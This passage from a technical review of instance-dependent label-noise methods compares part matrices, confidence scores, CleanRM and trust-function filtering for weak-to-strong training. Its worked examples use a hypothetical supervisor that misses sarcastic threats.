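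Reweighting works toward the same result during training. If the model gives the new message a probability of 0.8 of being harmful, the predicted probability of the weak label "harmful" is 0.8 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 0.23 = 0.334. A "harmful" label on this message then has a weight of 0.8 / 0.334 = 2.4 and a "safe" label 0.2 / 0.666 = 0.3, so the rarer label, "harmful", counts eight times as much.

### How the synthetic noise works

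To test the method against known flip rates, Xia and colleagues wrote a noise generator:

1. Draw a flip rate *q* for each input from a bell curve centered on the target noise rate, with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1.
2. For each true class, draw a table of random weights.
3. Multiply the input's features by the table for its class, which gives a score for every possible label, and discard the score of the true one.
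4. Turn the remaining scores into probabilities that add up to *q*, by exponentiating and rescaling them. The true label keeps the probability 1 − *q*.
5. Draw the noisy label from these probabilities.

Other researchers have adopted the generator. *ε-Softmax* (2025), which proposes a noise-robust training method, uses it for its instance-dependent tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

Only the choice of the wrong class depends on the input. Step 1 draws the flip rate without using the input, so nothing in an image predicts whether its label is wrong, and hard images get no more wrong labels than easy ones. With two classes, there is only one wrong class to choose, so the procedure produces random flips that a class-level matrix describes correctly. The procedure therefore can't test input-dependent corrections on yes-or-no tasks, such as the language tasks in Burns and colleagues' work.

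With more classes, averaging over similar images gives a student the target share of wrong labels for every kind of image. At targets up to 40%, the true label is still the most common one for each kind, so a flexible student with unlimited data would need no correction. At 50%, the true label can tie with a wrong one, because nearly all of the flip probability goes to a single wrong class. This concentration occurs because the random weights act on thousands of pixel values, so the scores in step 3 typically differ by tens of units.

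Oyen and colleagues tried a similar rule on artificial data, and it lowered accuracy about as much as class-level noise did. A method's success on this generator's labels is therefore weak evidence that it can handle a supervisor whose errors are concentrated on certain inputs. Islam and colleagues criticize generators that use an input's features because the transformations that produce the wrong labels are often hard to interpret.

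### Accuracy on synthetic and real noise

Xia and colleagues added noise at rates from 10% to 50% to four image datasets and to a set of newsgroup posts in 20 classes, and repeated each test five times. They compared their method with ten others, including three that use a class-level matrix. These are the test accuracies on CIFAR-10, in percent:

| Training method | 10% noise | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
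|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 74.5 | 68.2 | 60.5 | 49.8 | 38.9 |
| Forward, class-level matrix | 73.5 | 69.0 | 60.2 | 47.2 | 40.8 |
| Forward, part matrices | 76.0 | 73.5 | 65.3 | 49.9 | 46.9 |
| Reweighting, class-level matrix | 74.6 | 68.4 | 62.6 | 50.1 | 41.1 |
| Reweighting, part matrices | 78.7 | 75.0 | 71.9 | 56.2 | 49.1 |
| T-Revision (class-level matrix with slack) | 74.6 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 50.4 | 42.6 |
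| Reweighting, part matrices with slack | 79.0 | 76.1 | 72.3 | 58.6 | 54.0 |

Replacing the class-level matrix with part matrices gained 3 to 6 points with forward correction and 4 to 9 points with reweighting. The class-level corrections were hardly better than no correction. An ideal student would need no correction at noise rates up to 40%, so the gains at those rates must come from how a network learns from limited data, for example from memorizing fewer wrong labels.

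The advantage was smaller elsewhere. On photographs of house numbers, the full method differed significantly from T-Revision only once the noise reached 40%. On clothing pictures, it did so only at 50%, where it led by 7 points. On newsgroup posts, the only text in the tests, the full method beat T-Revision by 1 to 2 points at noise rates up to 40% and by 3.5 points at 50%. With forward correction and no slack variable, part matrices gained 0.4 points at 50%.

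Xia and colleagues also measured how well the matrices fit on CIFAR-10 at 50% noise. For each test image, they added up the absolute differences between the estimated and the true row, which can total at most 2. The average error was 0.945 for the class-level matrix, 0.832 for 20 part matrices and 0.800 for 20 part matrices with slack. About 0.16 of this error is unavoidable, because the random flip rates differ from 50% by 8 points on average and each difference counts twice. Most of the avoidable error remained even with part matrices, and changing the number of parts between 10 and 20 made little difference. The generator does not build its noise from parts, so this was a fair test of whether a mixture can approximate noise of another kind.

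The experiment on real noise used the million web-labeled photographs of Clothing1M, with no curated labels for training or model selection. Accuracy was 68.9% without correction. Part matrices raised the accuracy of forward correction from 69.9% to 70.1% and of reweighting from 70.4% to 71.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, against 71.0% for T-Revision. Xia and colleagues took these gains as a sign that the noise is instance-dependent. Chen and colleagues' test gives much stronger evidence of that, and the gains, about one point at most, are small next to the share of predictable errors found in that test. The Clothing1M results also lack standard deviations.

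### Clear anchor points and unclear inputs

Weak models fail mostly on inputs that are unclear to them, but anchor points are clear cases. A NeurIPS 2020 reviewer of *Part-dependent Label Noise* objected that anchor points are usually easy samples and that parts learned from them might not represent the hard ones. In their published reply, Xia and colleagues explained that they learn the parts from all training examples and use anchor points only for the part matrices. The reviewer, who had also raised other points, then changed the verdict from a marginal to a clear acceptance.

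The reply answers only half of the objection. Hard inputs help to define the parts, but the error rates attached to those parts still come from easy inputs. Suppose the harmful anchor messages in the example were 95% and 90% plain instead of 80% and 50%. The true frequencies of the label "harmful" would be 87% and 84%. If the network estimated the second as 86%, the equations would give the supervisor a catch rate of 68% for joking tone instead of 30%. With the original anchor points, the same two-point error would have given 35%. The data do not constrain the matrix of a part that has no weight at any anchor point.

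More anchor points would average out random errors of this kind, but the way the method chooses them creates a bias. Xia and colleagues had no known anchor points in their experiments and took them from the noisy data, as Patrini and colleagues did. This selects inputs that the supervisor labels consistently. If the supervisor calls every sarcastic threat safe, none of them will become an anchor point for the harmful class. The network will be confident that they are safe, so the method may use them as anchor points for the safe class, where they would count as evidence that the supervisor makes no mistakes. The part matrices would then be close to the identity matrix, which would correct nothing.

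A false anchor point also distorts the matrix in milder cases. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* shows that the estimated row becomes a blend of the true rows. With the message-screening matrix from earlier, an input that is only 80% likely to be harmful gives an estimate of 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58 where the true entry is 0.7. The same paper gives an example where changing two entries by 2% of the matrix's total changes the predicted class. De Juan and colleagues found their group-based estimates more accurate than an anchor-based one for class-level noise on almost all datasets. The problem is probably worse outside image recognition because, as *Beyond Images* (2022) points out, certainty about the class is hard to reach when the features are less informative.

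The slack variable cannot correct errors in individual part matrices because it adds the same adjustment to every input's matrix. When another reviewer asked about using separate slack variables for different matrices, Xia and colleagues answered that there would be too many parameters to learn.

A few well-chosen gold labels would help more. When every input has one correct answer, any gold-labeled input is an anchor point, however hard it is. A developer could collect gold labels for joking messages and use them to estimate the matrix rows for those messages. Xia and colleagues agreed in their reply that a small trusted dataset could improve the matrices, but they did not test one.

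### Weights, mixtures and noisy features

Reusing the weights is a separate weakness. A single sarcastic remark may make up 5% of a long message's representation and still determine how the supervisor labels the message. If the supervisor always fails on sarcasm and flips 10% of everything else, the mixture predicts a flip rate of 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 100% = 14.5%, although the true rate for that message is close to 100%. Xia and colleagues wrote in their reply that they were the first to assume that the two sets of weights agree. They supported this assumption with research on how people perceive objects, but they have not measured the agreement directly.

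An average also cannot fall outside the range of the values averaged. If the supervisor handles jokes and threats well but fails on threats phrased as jokes, no mixture of a joke matrix and a threat matrix will predict the failure. The developer would need a separate part for the combination.

The representation may be unreliable, because it comes from a network trained on the weak labels. Xia and colleagues accepted this criticism from the first reviewer, but replied that networks learn from the correct labels before they memorize the wrong ones, so one can stop training early, when validation accuracy is highest. That works for scattered errors. But the validation labels in their experiments were also noisy, and if a weak model had produced them, they would contain the same systematic errors as the training labels. A student that copied those errors would then score higher on the validation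 set.

### Later comparisons and a newer mixture

Recent papers do not always compare their methods with part matrices, even when one would expect them to. *Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* mistakenly cites the part-matrix method as assuming noise independent of the input, and leaves it out of the experiments. On CIFAR-10 with 50% instance-dependent noise, that paper's own method reached 78.4% accuracy and T-Revision 49.0%. This 29-point lead is much larger than the 11-point lead of part matrices over T-Revision in the 2020 tests, but the two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because T-Revision scored 42.6% in 2020. Most of the newer method's lead also has little to do with the matrix, since a version without its input-dependent component still reached 75.6%.

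*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that methods that estimate a single transition matrix do substantially worse under instance-dependent noise than under symmetric noise. This result supports the motivation for part matrices but is not a test of them.

The best recent evidence for mixing matrices comes from Ren (2026), in *MIND*, which uses the same formula on labels produced by models but neither cites nor tests the 2020 method. The task is to label every point in a three-dimensional scan of a room as wall, chair and so on. The supervisors are existing segmentation models, and the worst of them mislabels about 40% of the points. Ren scores the students by the overlap between predicted and true regions, as a percentage averaged over the classes. On labels from the worst supervisor, the scores were:

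| Training method | Score |
|---|---|
| No correction | 33.2 |
| One matrix | 34.1 |
| 16 mixed matrices, no pressure to keep the parts distinct | 37.4 |
| 16 mixed matrices, full method | 40.6 |

One matrix for all inputs gained less than a point, while the full mixture gained more than seven. Ren argues that such supervisors fail on particular shapes, such as thin objects, and found that some of the learned parts lined up with edges and flat surfaces. In another test, Ren used the answers of OpenSeg, a vision-language model, as weak labels. OpenSeg scored 43.2, and a student trained on its labels scored 44.2 with ordinary training and 51.3 with the mixture, which suggests that the approach can help a student outperform its supervisor.

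Ren's method fills its matrices without anchor points, using counts that compare the weak labels with the student's current predictions separately for each part. If the student has already copied an error, its prediction agrees with the weak label, so the error isn't counted. The proof that the matrices are identifiable still needs something like anchor points: for each type of error, a region where that type is certain and the weak label is usually right. Sarcastic threats that the supervisor always misses violate this condition.

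Other researchers also try to estimate a matrix for each input, but without building it from parts. For example, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022) assume in *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* that inputs close to each other have similar matrices.

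## Other methods that estimate noise separately for each input

Weak labels alone cannot determine a noise matrix for every input, so any method that estimates one must add information or an assumption. The 2020 survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* found only a few methods for instance-dependent noise, and most of those covered only two classes or small models such as logistic regression. Later methods handle deep networks and many classes, but whether they would help with a weak model's labels depends on the information or assumptions they add.

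### Confidence scores from the supervisor

Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, attach a score to every weak label: the probability that this label is correct for this input. A neural network supervisor already outputs such a number with its answer. Their method uses the scores as follows:

1. Train a network on the weak labels. Its output estimates how often an input like *x* gets each weak label.
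2. For an input with weak label *i*, estimate how often the supervisor would recognize a true member of class *i* there. By Bayes' rule, this is confidence × P(weak label *i* | x) / P(true class *i* | x). The main model's current prediction supplies the last term.
3. The score reveals nothing about the supervisor's error rates on the other classes, so use the average of the step 2 estimates for each of those.
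4. Divide the remaining probability in each row among the wrong classes in fixed proportions, estimated from anchor points.
5. Train the main model for one pass through the data, using forward correction with each input's own matrix. Then return to step 2.

Suppose a message has the weak label "harmful" with a confidence of 0.9, similar messages get that label 60% of the time, and the main model currently gives it an 80% chance of being harmful. The estimate in step 2 is 0.9 × 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.675, so the supervisor would miss about a third of harmful messages like this one.

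Step 4 assumes that the input affects whether the supervisor errs but not which wrong class it then picks. With two classes, this always holds because there is only one wrong class.

Some of the tests come close to weak-to-strong training. Berthon and colleagues trained a classifier on a small clean part of CIFAR-10, adjusted its probabilities on a validation set so that they matched its accuracy, and used its top answers as labels. All the methods they compared did well when 25% of the labels were wrong, and theirs did best when 45% were wrong. In the same kind of test on photographs of house numbers, their method did best at both error rates.

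A supervisor that always gives its top answer is a problem for step 3. If it calls a certain message "safe" whatever the true class is, both rows of the true matrix for that message are the same, so the matrix has no inverse. All the information about the true class then comes from the confidence score. The class averages in step 3 hide this by replacing one of the rows with a more favorable one.

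The method therefore depends on how accurate the scores are on the inputs the supervisor gets wrong. Suppose the supervisor labels 1,000 messages "safe" with 95% confidence, and 50 of them are sarcastic threats. The scores are perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 messages, but the right score for each of the 50 would be 0, and the method treats their labels as almost certainly correct. Berthon and colleagues tested inaccurate scores on artificial data by adding random errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.6, and accuracy held up well. However, random errors average out over similar inputs, and overconfidence about sarcasm would not.

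### A network that predicts the matrix

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Instance-dependent Bayes-label Transition Matrix using a Deep Neural Network*, assume instead that no flip rate exceeds some limit ρ. The rows of their matrix stand for an input's most probable true class, called the Bayes label, rather than its true label. The input fully determines its Bayes label, and for some inputs weak labels alone are enough to infer it.

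Suppose there are two classes, and class 1 is at most 50% likely to be the true class of an input. The weak label can then be 1 in at most half of cases because the true class is 1, plus a share ρ of the other half because of flips, for a total of at most (1 + ρ) / 2. If the weak label is 1 more often than this, the input's Bayes label must be class 1. With ρ = 0.3, the threshold is 65%.

Yang and colleagues collect the inputs that pass this test and train a second network on them to output a matrix for each input. Each collected input trains only the row for its own Bayes label, so the network learns the other rows from inputs in other classes. They then freeze this network and train the classifier on all the weak labels by forward correction, with a separate matrix for each input. The approach assumes that the noise follows the same patterns on inputs that failed the test as on those that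 passed.

The experiments used noise with flip rates of up to 0.6, which calls for a threshold of 80%, but kept ρ at 0.3 throughout to avoid tuning. Some of the inferred Bayes labels may therefore have been wrong. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 7 to 13 percentage points higher than with forward correction using one matrix.

A weak model would break the limit in a more damaging way. Sarcastic threats that it always labels as safe would pass the test with the Bayes label "safe" and mislead the second network. The same threats can also become false anchor points for part matrices.

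### Similar inputs, similar matrices

The smoothness method of Cheng and colleagues starts from the same collection of confident inputs. It predicts a matrix for each one and adds a penalty to the training loss:

- For each input, find its seven nearest neighbors that have the same weak label, and penalize differences between their matrices.
- Find its seven nearest neighbors that have other weak labels, and reward differences between their matrices.

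The first half of the penalty reflects the idea that a person who misreads one blurry photograph will probably misread a similar one in the same way. The second half is harder to justify, because two nearly identical messages can get different weak labels by chance, and a message's flip rate doesn't depend on which label is drawn. Cheng and colleagues argue that each weak label depends on only one row of the matrix, so inputs with different labels depend on different rows.

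The smoothness assumption suits weak models better than a limit on flip rates, since a model that misses one sarcastic threat will usually miss others. The assumption fails where a small change in wording changes the supervisor's behavior, for example if adding "just kidding" makes it miss a threat. The distances also come from a network trained on the weak labels, and that network may not separate sarcastic messages from literal ones.

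Cheng and colleagues suggest that smoothness would determine the matrices uniquely, given unlimited data. The earlier example of two worlds with identical weak labels is evidence against this. In each world, all the sarcastic messages share one matrix, so the matrices are as smooth as possible across those messages, yet the right answers differ between the two worlds. The method needs the confident inputs to determine the right answers in such cases, and those inputs have the weakness described above.

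### Correcting an average instead of each input

*A Second-Order Approach to Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise* (Zhu, Liu and Liu, 2020) avoids using a separate matrix for every input in the loss, because errors in many small estimates may add up. It builds on the peer loss described earlier. Under class-level noise, the expected peer loss on weak labels equals its value on clean labels multiplied by 1 − μ − ν, where μ and ν are the flip rates of the two classes. This factor is constant, so it doesn't change which model is best.

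When flip rates vary, each group of inputs gets its own factor. With flip rates of 5% on easy items and 40% on hard ones, the factors are 0.9 and 0.2, so a hard item counts 22% as much as an easy one. If the flip rate on hard items is 60%, as in the running example of a supervisor with 84% accuracy, their factor is −0.2, and training rewards wrong answers on those items.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected peer loss has a class-level part and two covariances, which measure how much two quantities vary together across inputs. The first covariance is between 1 − μ(x) − ν(x) and whether the model is wrong, and the second is between μ(x) − ν(x) and whether the model predicts class 1. Subtracting both leaves an ordinary class-level problem. To estimate the covariances, the method trains a first model that resists memorizing noise, keeps the weak labels that have a low loss under it, replaces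 the rest with the first model's predictions, and treats the resulting labels as true.

The method then depends on how accurate these substitute labels are. In the running example, the theorem for balanced classes gives an upper bound on the error that is above 100% without the covariances, so it guarantees nothing. With them, the bound is about 10% if 95% of the substitute labels are right, and 41% if 80% are. A first model that has learned the supervisor's errors on all the hard items gets exactly 80% right, and in that case ordinary training already gives an error of 20%. The bound describes the worst case, but it offers no assurance where the errors are systematic.

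Most of the measured gain remained when the covariances were left out. On CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, accuracy was 66.6% for forward correction with one matrix, 77.7% for the version without covariances and 79.8% for the full method. On CIFAR-100 with 40% wrong labels, the figures were 42.8%, 59.0% and 63.2%. Each figure is the highest accuracy on the clean test set at any point in training, and a developer without gold labels could not have identified that point.

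### Gains on artificial and real noise

All four methods have results on Clothing1M, the web-labeled clothing photographs, and three have comparable figures on CIFAR-10 with artificial noise. The CIFAR-10 columns show the gain in percentage points over forward correction with one matrix in the same experiment:

| Method | CIFAR-10, 20% wrong | CIFAR-10, 40% wrong | Clothing1M: one matrix → method |
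|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence scores (Berthon and colleagues) | – | – | 60.6% → 73.4% |
| Predicted matrix (Yang and colleagues) | +9.3 | +13.3 | 69.9% → 73.3% |
| Predicted matrix, rerun by Cheng and colleagues | −1.5 | −0.6 | – |
| Smooth matrices (Cheng and colleagues) | +2.6 | +5.7 | 69.8% → 73.3% |
| Covariances (Zhu and colleagues) | +4.8 | +5.6 | 70.8% → 74.2% |

The second and third rows cover the same method and the same kind of noise, but their results differ on whether the method helps. In the rerun, it did worse than a single matrix at all five noise rates on CIFAR-10, but better at all five on house numbers. Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 with 20% wrong labels reached 71.5% in the original experiment and 86.9% in the rerun. The original didn't use data augmentation, which creates extra training examples by cropping and flipping images, and the rerun probably did. Augmentation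 makes it harder for a network to memorize individual labels, which leaves less for a correction to fix.

The artificial noise also imitates a weak model's errors poorly. All three projects used versions of the generator from the work on part matrices, in which the chance of an error does not depend on the image. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* instead builds noise from a model's predictions and uncertainty.

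On the real labels of Clothing1M, three of the four gains are between 3.3 and 3.5 points. The fourth, for confidence scores, is almost 13 points, but it is inflated. Its baseline is 60.6%, well below the 68.9% that ordinary training reaches in the other papers, partly because the network was smaller. The confidence scores also came from a classifier trained on the dataset's curated labels, which forward correction does not normally use.

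Even the gains of about 3 points are weak evidence that estimating noise separately for each input helps, because two methods that estimate no flip rates did about as well as those that do, or better. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, their method reached 73.2% without the covariances, and Cheng and colleagues measured 74.7% for DivideMix. Adding smooth matrices to DivideMix raised its accuracy by 0.15 points on Clothing1M and by 1.2 points on Food-101N, a set of food photographs with about 20% wrong labels.

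### Errors that gather near the class boundary

Another way to make the problem solvable is to assume boundary noise, in which errors happen mostly where two classes meet. Berthon and colleagues note that this assumption is hard to apply to inputs with thousands of dimensions and that earlier models of boundary noise covered only two classes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* lists a related condition, named after Alexandre Tsybakov, under which the flip rate can approach one half on only a limited share of inputs.

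Progressive label correction (2021) uses the boundary assumption without estimating a matrix. It relies on weak labels being mostly right deep inside each class. The method trains a network on the weak labels and replaces a label wherever the network scores another class higher by a wide margin. It then retrains on the corrected labels and gradually lowers the required margin, so the corrections spread from the middle of each class toward the boundary.

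In the running example, this method would make the labels worse. Of the 1,000 items in a class, 40 easy ones and 120 hard ones have the wrong label. The network gives easy items a 95% chance of the right class, so the method soon repairs the 40 easy errors. On hard items, the network gives the wrong class 60% and the right class 40%. Once the required margin falls below 20 points, the method overwrites the 80 correct labels on hard items, leaving 200 wrong labels, up from 160 at the start. The assumption fails for the hard items because most of their labels are wrong, wherever they lie relative to the true boundary.

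### One flip rate per input

Aydın, De Vos and Bertrand (2026), in *Resurfacing the Instance-only Dependent Label Noise Model through Loss Correction*, return to an older, simpler noise model for two-class tasks. Each input has a single flip rate regardless of its true class, so there is one number to estimate per input instead of a matrix. They offer several ways to estimate it with little computation. They also show that minimizing the corrected loss on weak labels leads to minimizing the clean error, provided that minimizing the ordinary loss gives the right decisions, as it does with cross-entropy. They test on images, audio and tabular data, using neural networks and gradient-boosted machines, which combine many small decision trees.

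The 2016 work on input-dependent corruption and its 2018 journal version, *Learning from binary labels with instance-dependent noise*, prove that in theory this kind of noise needs no correction while the flip rates stay below one half. A correction can still help when data are limited or when the developer needs probabilities as well as decisions. If an answer has a 90% chance of being good and the flip rate is 30%, a student trained on the weak labels learns 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66. The decision is still right, but the probability has moved toward one half, by an amount that varies with the input's flip rate. This matters for reward models because training a chatbot uses the score itself.

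The assumption of equal rates fits poorly when a supervisor errs in only one direction. Suppose it labels every sarcastic message safe. Its flip rate is then 100% on the harmful ones and 0% on the safe ones. Under a single flip rate below one half, a group whose labels are all "safe" must contain only safe messages and have a flip rate of zero, so the method would leave all of these labels unchanged.

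### Flip rates from a few gold labels

CleanRM, the October 2026 method of Pan and colleagues for reward models, allows two flip rates for every input and uses gold labels to find them. The data are chatbot answers with a yes-or-no judgment each, such as helpful or not. Let μ(x) be the chance that a good answer gets a bad judgment and ν(x) the chance of the reverse. The first stage estimates them:

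1. A small network reads an answer and outputs a guess for both rates.
2. The two-class inversion turns each weak label into a recovered label, (label − ν) / (1 − μ − ν), with the label written as 1 or 0.
3. The method compares the recovered items with the gold items by optimal transport, which finds the cheapest way to match one collection of points to another. The cost of matching two items is the difference between their labels plus the distance between their texts in a language model's internal representation.
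4. The network adjusts its guesses to lower the total cost, and the process repeats.

The distance term stops the method from matching only the overall share of good answers while pairing unrelated texts.

The second stage trains the reward model with backward correction, using each answer's own two rates instead of the class rates. If the rates are right, the usual guarantee of backward correction holds at every input. The correction requires μ(x) + ν(x) < 1, and as the sum approaches 1, the loss becomes sensitive to small errors in the estimated rates. If both rates are 45%, the weak label's loss has a weight of 5.5 and the opposite label's loss has a weight of −4.5. If both are estimated at 42% instead, the weights are 3.6 and −2.6.

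Pan and colleagues also prove that the estimated rates approach the true ones, but under strong conditions. The distribution of recovered labels must already match the true distribution around each input, and every input must have both truly good and truly bad answers among its close neighbors. Inputs far from the class boundary are unlikely to have both.

The theorem also describes the average weak label for each true class, whereas step 2 inverts single labels. With rates of 0.3 and 0.1, a weak label of 1 becomes 1.5 and a weak label of 0 becomes −0.17. Over many good answers these average to 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1, which is the correct label. But inverting a single wrong label never moves it closer to the truth, so an item-by-item comparison gives the lowest cost when both estimated rates are zero. Pan and colleagues rescale the costs within each batch of data, which complicates this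 argument, but the theorem does not rule out estimates of zero.

The experiments are better evidence that the estimates are useful. Pan and colleagues took three datasets of rated answers, set aside 5% of the training data as gold labels, and flipped labels in the rest. The flip rates varied by answer because they came from the predictions of a reward model trained on the clean data. The table shows R² on clean test data, where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value is worse than that.

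| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Forward correction, one matrix | −0.100 | 0.403 | 0.684 |
| Gold Loss Correction, one matrix | 0.076 | 0.422 | 0.702 |
| CleanRM with one flip rate for all inputs | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| One rate per input (Aydın and colleagues) | 0.258 | 0.443 | 0.757 |
| TrainRef | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
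| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Replacing the separate rates with one shared rate removed most of CleanRM's gain over no correction on PKU-SafeRLHF, about half of it on HelpSteer and 60% on UltraFeedback. Gold Loss Correction also had the gold labels, so its low scores show how much using one matrix hurts performance. The method of Aydın and colleagues used no gold labels and still did better than both class-level corrections on all three datasets. This is the best evidence here that a rough rate for each input can work better than an exact rate for the class.

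CleanRM has a much smaller lead over TrainRef, a 2026 method that cleans the training data with a small trusted set and does not model flip rates. With four larger or newer language models as the base, CleanRM's R² on PKU-SafeRLHF was 0.010 to 0.017 higher than TrainRef's. CleanRM did not have the lowest average absolute error on any of the three datasets. On HelpSteer, its error was 0.163, compared with 0.076 for the method of Aydın and colleagues.

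With the same estimated rates, backward correction did better than forward correction on HelpSteer (R² of 0.343 against 0.232), whereas Patrini and colleagues found the opposite on images. Pan and colleagues attribute forward correction's lower score to its being unbiased only in the limit of unlimited data.

The better reward models also led to safer chatbots when Pan and colleagues used them to train two language models by reinforcement learning. Qwen3-8B's safety score on HarmBench, a test made of harmful requests, was 0.665 with the uncorrected reward model, 0.749 with TrainRef and 0.794 with CleanRM.

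When a weak supervisor makes systematic errors, CleanRM's gold labels have to include the inputs on which the supervisor fails. If 5% of 10,000 answers are chosen at random for gold labels, only about five will come from a slice that covers 1% of the data. Pan and colleagues found that more gold labels helped little when the average flip rate was 5% but clearly more when it was 15%, so such a slice would probably need more than its proportional share of gold labels.

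The other limit is that the two rates must add up to less than 1, which excludes many of the inputs on which the supervisor is usually wrong. This requirement allows a supervisor that never rejects a good answer and misses 60% of the bad answers of some kind, but not one that misses all of them. It also excludes the hard items in the running example, where both rates are 60%. No single permitted pair of rates corrects the hard items of both classes. With rates of 60% for class 1 and 0% for class 0, the inversion changes the noisy probability of a hard class-1 item from 0.40 to 1, which is correct, but changes that of a hard class-0 item from 0.60 to 1.5, when the correct value is 0. Swapping the two rates corrects class 0 but makes class 1 worse. The network could choose the right pair for each item only if it could already distinguish the two classes.

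## Predicting which weak labels are wrong

A transition matrix covers the labels that the supervisor could have given an input, including the one it gave. A developer who only wants a cleaner training set needs just one number for each weak label, an estimate of how likely the label is to be correct. The developer can then drop the labels with the lowest estimates before training the student.

### The sample sieve

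An early version of this idea takes the score from the student itself. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with Instance-Dependent Label Noise*, a different group from the one behind the smooth matrices, sift the training set repeatedly while the network learns:

1. Train the network on the weak labels, with an extra term in the loss that encourages confident predictions.
2. For each item, compute the loss against every possible label and take the average.
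3. Keep the item if the loss on its weak label is below that average, and drop it otherwise.
4. Train on the kept items, then test all the items again.

The threshold differs from item to item and can be computed without flip rates. With cross-entropy, step 3 keeps a label if the network gives it a probability above the geometric mean of all the class probabilities. If the class probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the geometric mean is 0.26, so the sieve keeps the label if it is one of the first two classes and drops it if it is the third. With two classes, the sieve keeps a label exactly when the network gives it a probability above one half.

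The sieve never drops a correct label if the network gives the true class a probability above 1/K, where K is the number of classes. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the sieve separates right from wrong labels perfectly. This second result requires the true label to be the most probable weak label at every input, and that condition fails whenever a weak model consistently gets an item wrong.

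In the running example, a network that learns to imitate the supervisor gives hard items a 60% chance of belonging to the wrong class. In each class of 1,000, the sieve drops the 40 wrong labels on easy items, but on hard items it drops the 80 right labels and keeps the 120 wrong ones. The error rate falls from 16% to 13.6%, but every remaining label on a hard item is wrong.

The sieve did well on artificial noise. On CIFAR-10 with 60% wrong labels, accuracy was 44.6% without correction, 41.6% with forward correction using one matrix, and 79.7% with the sieve. Accuracy rose to 85.5% when the network also learned from the dropped images without their labels. But the noise came from the part-matrix generator, which mislabels easy and hard images alike.

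### A network that reads the supervisor's hidden state

Uzunoğlu and colleagues learn the score from gold labels instead. They use the term trust function for any function that rates how reliable a weak label is, and theirs is a small neural network. The supervisor first answers questions from a dataset with gold labels. For each answer, they record the supervisor's hidden state (the list of numbers in its last layer) at the final token, which is a word or part of a word. The small network learns to predict from these numbers whether the answer is correct. It then scores the supervisor's labels on a new dataset, and the student trains on the highest-scoring labels.

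The table shows how well this worked with supervisors of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Labels to be scored | Source of the gold labels | AUC | Right labels among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five sets of multiple-choice questions | MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 0.92 | 98% |
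| Omni-MATH (olympiad problems) | MATH | 0.83 | 69% |
| MATH | GSM8K | 0.84 | 95% |
| Chess puzzles | Other chess puzzles | 0.91 | 95% |

The chess supervisor found the best move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, so a kept set that is 95% right is a large improvement. But the network needs a fair number of gold labels. In a separate chess test, the AUC was 0.76 with 100 gold examples, 0.84 with 1,000 and 0.96 with 50,000.

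The multiple-choice figure is probably too high, because the network had probably seen many of the ARC and OpenBookQA questions in training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on about 100,000 MMLU questions and then scored labels on ARC, OpenBookQA, SciQ and SocialIQA. According to GitCode's *Dataset Card for MMLU*, the 99,842 auxiliary training questions of MMLU come from ARC, OpenBookQA and other question sets. A copy that ncoop57 uploaded as *mmmlu* has files for ARC and OpenBookQA but none named after SciQ or SocialIQA. The AUC was at least 0.997 on the two parts of ARC and on OpenBookQA, but 0.85 on SciQ and 0.76 on SocialIQA. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the strong transfer to MMLU's size, which may also have contributed.

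The score also depends on the task format. A network trained on chess and applied to multiple-choice questions had an AUC of 0.56, barely better than guessing.

### Whether class alone could explain the score

Under class-conditional noise, all harmful messages are equally likely to be mislabeled, whatever they contain, so no score based on the messages alone can predict better than chance which of them have wrong labels.

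The AUCs in the table don't test this directly, because the network reads the supervisor's state after the supervisor has answered. If that state contains traces of the right answer, the network could compare them with the answer given and detect even purely random errors. A better test uses only the question. In the chess experiments, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tried the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the supervisor had produced a move, and got an AUC of 0.74.

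Class alone can also produce a score above 0.5 if some classes have more errors than others. For two equally common classes, a score that knows only the true class has

AUC = 1/2 + (share of wrong labels in the worse class − share of right labels in the worse class) / 2

With the message-screening matrix, a score based only on class has an AUC of 0.66, because 75% of the wrong labels and 44% of the right ones fall on harmful messages. Flip rates of 40% and 5% would give 0.75. An AUC of 0.74 on a yes-or-no task would be weak evidence that errors depend on more than the class, unless the developer also computed the class-only score for comparison. These experiments did not include that score.

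In chess, however, the class is the best move, and there are thousands of possible moves. To use differences in error rate between moves, the network would have to work out the best move from the supervisor's representation of the puzzle, and the supervisor rarely finds that move. The network more likely detects features of the position, such as how hard it is, which is good evidence that the errors are not random within a class. The evidence is weaker for multiple-choice questions, where the class is the letter of the right option and a small model may favor one letter.

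### Students trained on the filtered labels

To compare ways of choosing labels, Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave every student in a comparison the same number of training examples. These are some of the resulting test accuracies:

| Test and student | Randomly chosen weak labels | Filtered weak labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, OLMo2 13B | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| Multiple choice, Qwen3 14B | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
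| AIME, Qwen3 4B | 19.6% | 22.0% | 22.9% |
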